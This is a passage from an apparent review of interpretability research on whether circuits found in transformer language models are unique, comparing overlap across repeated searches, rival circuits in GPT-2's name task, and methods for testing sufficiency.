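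The random sets had little chance of containing the connections that copying needs. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the connections. If copying needs even three particular connections in a row, a random set of that size contains all three about once in 45,000 draws. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not require the random connections to form a path from input to output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from such paths, which makes the comparison fairer.

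### Different sets that pass the same tests

The 75 circuits also did well on stricter tests. Removing any of them reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, and in the four larger models each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. But repeated searches on the same kind of words found different connections. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches. The circuits still performed about equally well on one another's prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

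Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one group of words may not be a mechanism specialised for those words. When added to the connections shared by all five groups, they helped on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, then tested the method on the six that learned both rules and relied on different components for each. Circuits for the two rules overlapped much less (0.21) than circuits from repeated searches for the same rule (0.79), and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

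These results are about connections, and components may vary less. The connections shared by all five groups involved 48% to 91% of the components in the circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of those components, instead of only the shared ones, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Tests of heads, neurons or features also usually treat all of a component's outgoing connections together, so two searches might find the same components but different connections between them.

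In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for rival circuits. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For the sentences about Mary and John, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that each produced the right name every time with everything else set to zero. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both, about twice the overlap expected by chance. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

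Chen and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If the output is roughly a sum of many contributions, a huge number of subsets have nearly the same sum, and small differences don't change the model's answer. The same applies to a probe. If 20 components each supply 5% of a class contrast, there are 184,756 different sets of ten that each supply half of it.

The argument is weaker for a graded measure. If contributions simply add up and none is negative, two sets $A$ and $B$ with no members in common must satisfy

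$$f(A) + f(B) \le 1$$

so they can't both preserve the whole contrast. They can both reach 100% accuracy, however, because each needs only enough of the margin to put the right answer ahead. Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that stricter targets leave fewer rivals. With another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits for the name task was 6% when the search rewarded only the right answer and 34% when it had to match all of the model's predictions.

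They also argue that both circuits are active in the normal model, unlike backups, which take over after damage. This is doubtful, because removing the first circuit makes the model fail, even though it leaves about 31,000 connections, including 93% of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal caused failure, which may have made this result more likely.

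The smallest circuit found shows how a set can pass a keep-only test without matching the usual mechanism. It has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output, and picks the right name 86.7% of the time. That head is one of the two that normally lower the right name's score. The circuit probably keeps only what the head copies, not the inputs that determine where it attends. The head should then attend to all earlier words equally and suppress each in proportion to how often it appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more and the circuit would pick "Mary".

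Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that none is indispensable. However, removing all three from the circuits found earlier reduced those circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Good circuits reappeared when they searched separately on sentences where the recipient is named first and those where the recipient is named second. But within each group the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position.

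The most faithful of several rival component sets may not be the best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from repeated runs of the same search and found that the more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on new inputs. It is often better to keep the components that recur across most runs. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, connections that appeared for at least three of the five groups of words recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

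Ranking components by attribution score gives the same list every time on the same data, so repeating the ranking won't reveal rival sets. To look for them, a researcher can exclude the top-ranked components and search the rest for another set that passes the keep-only test. If one exists, the model may still normally use the top-ranked set, but that set's sufficiency alone is not evidence that it does.
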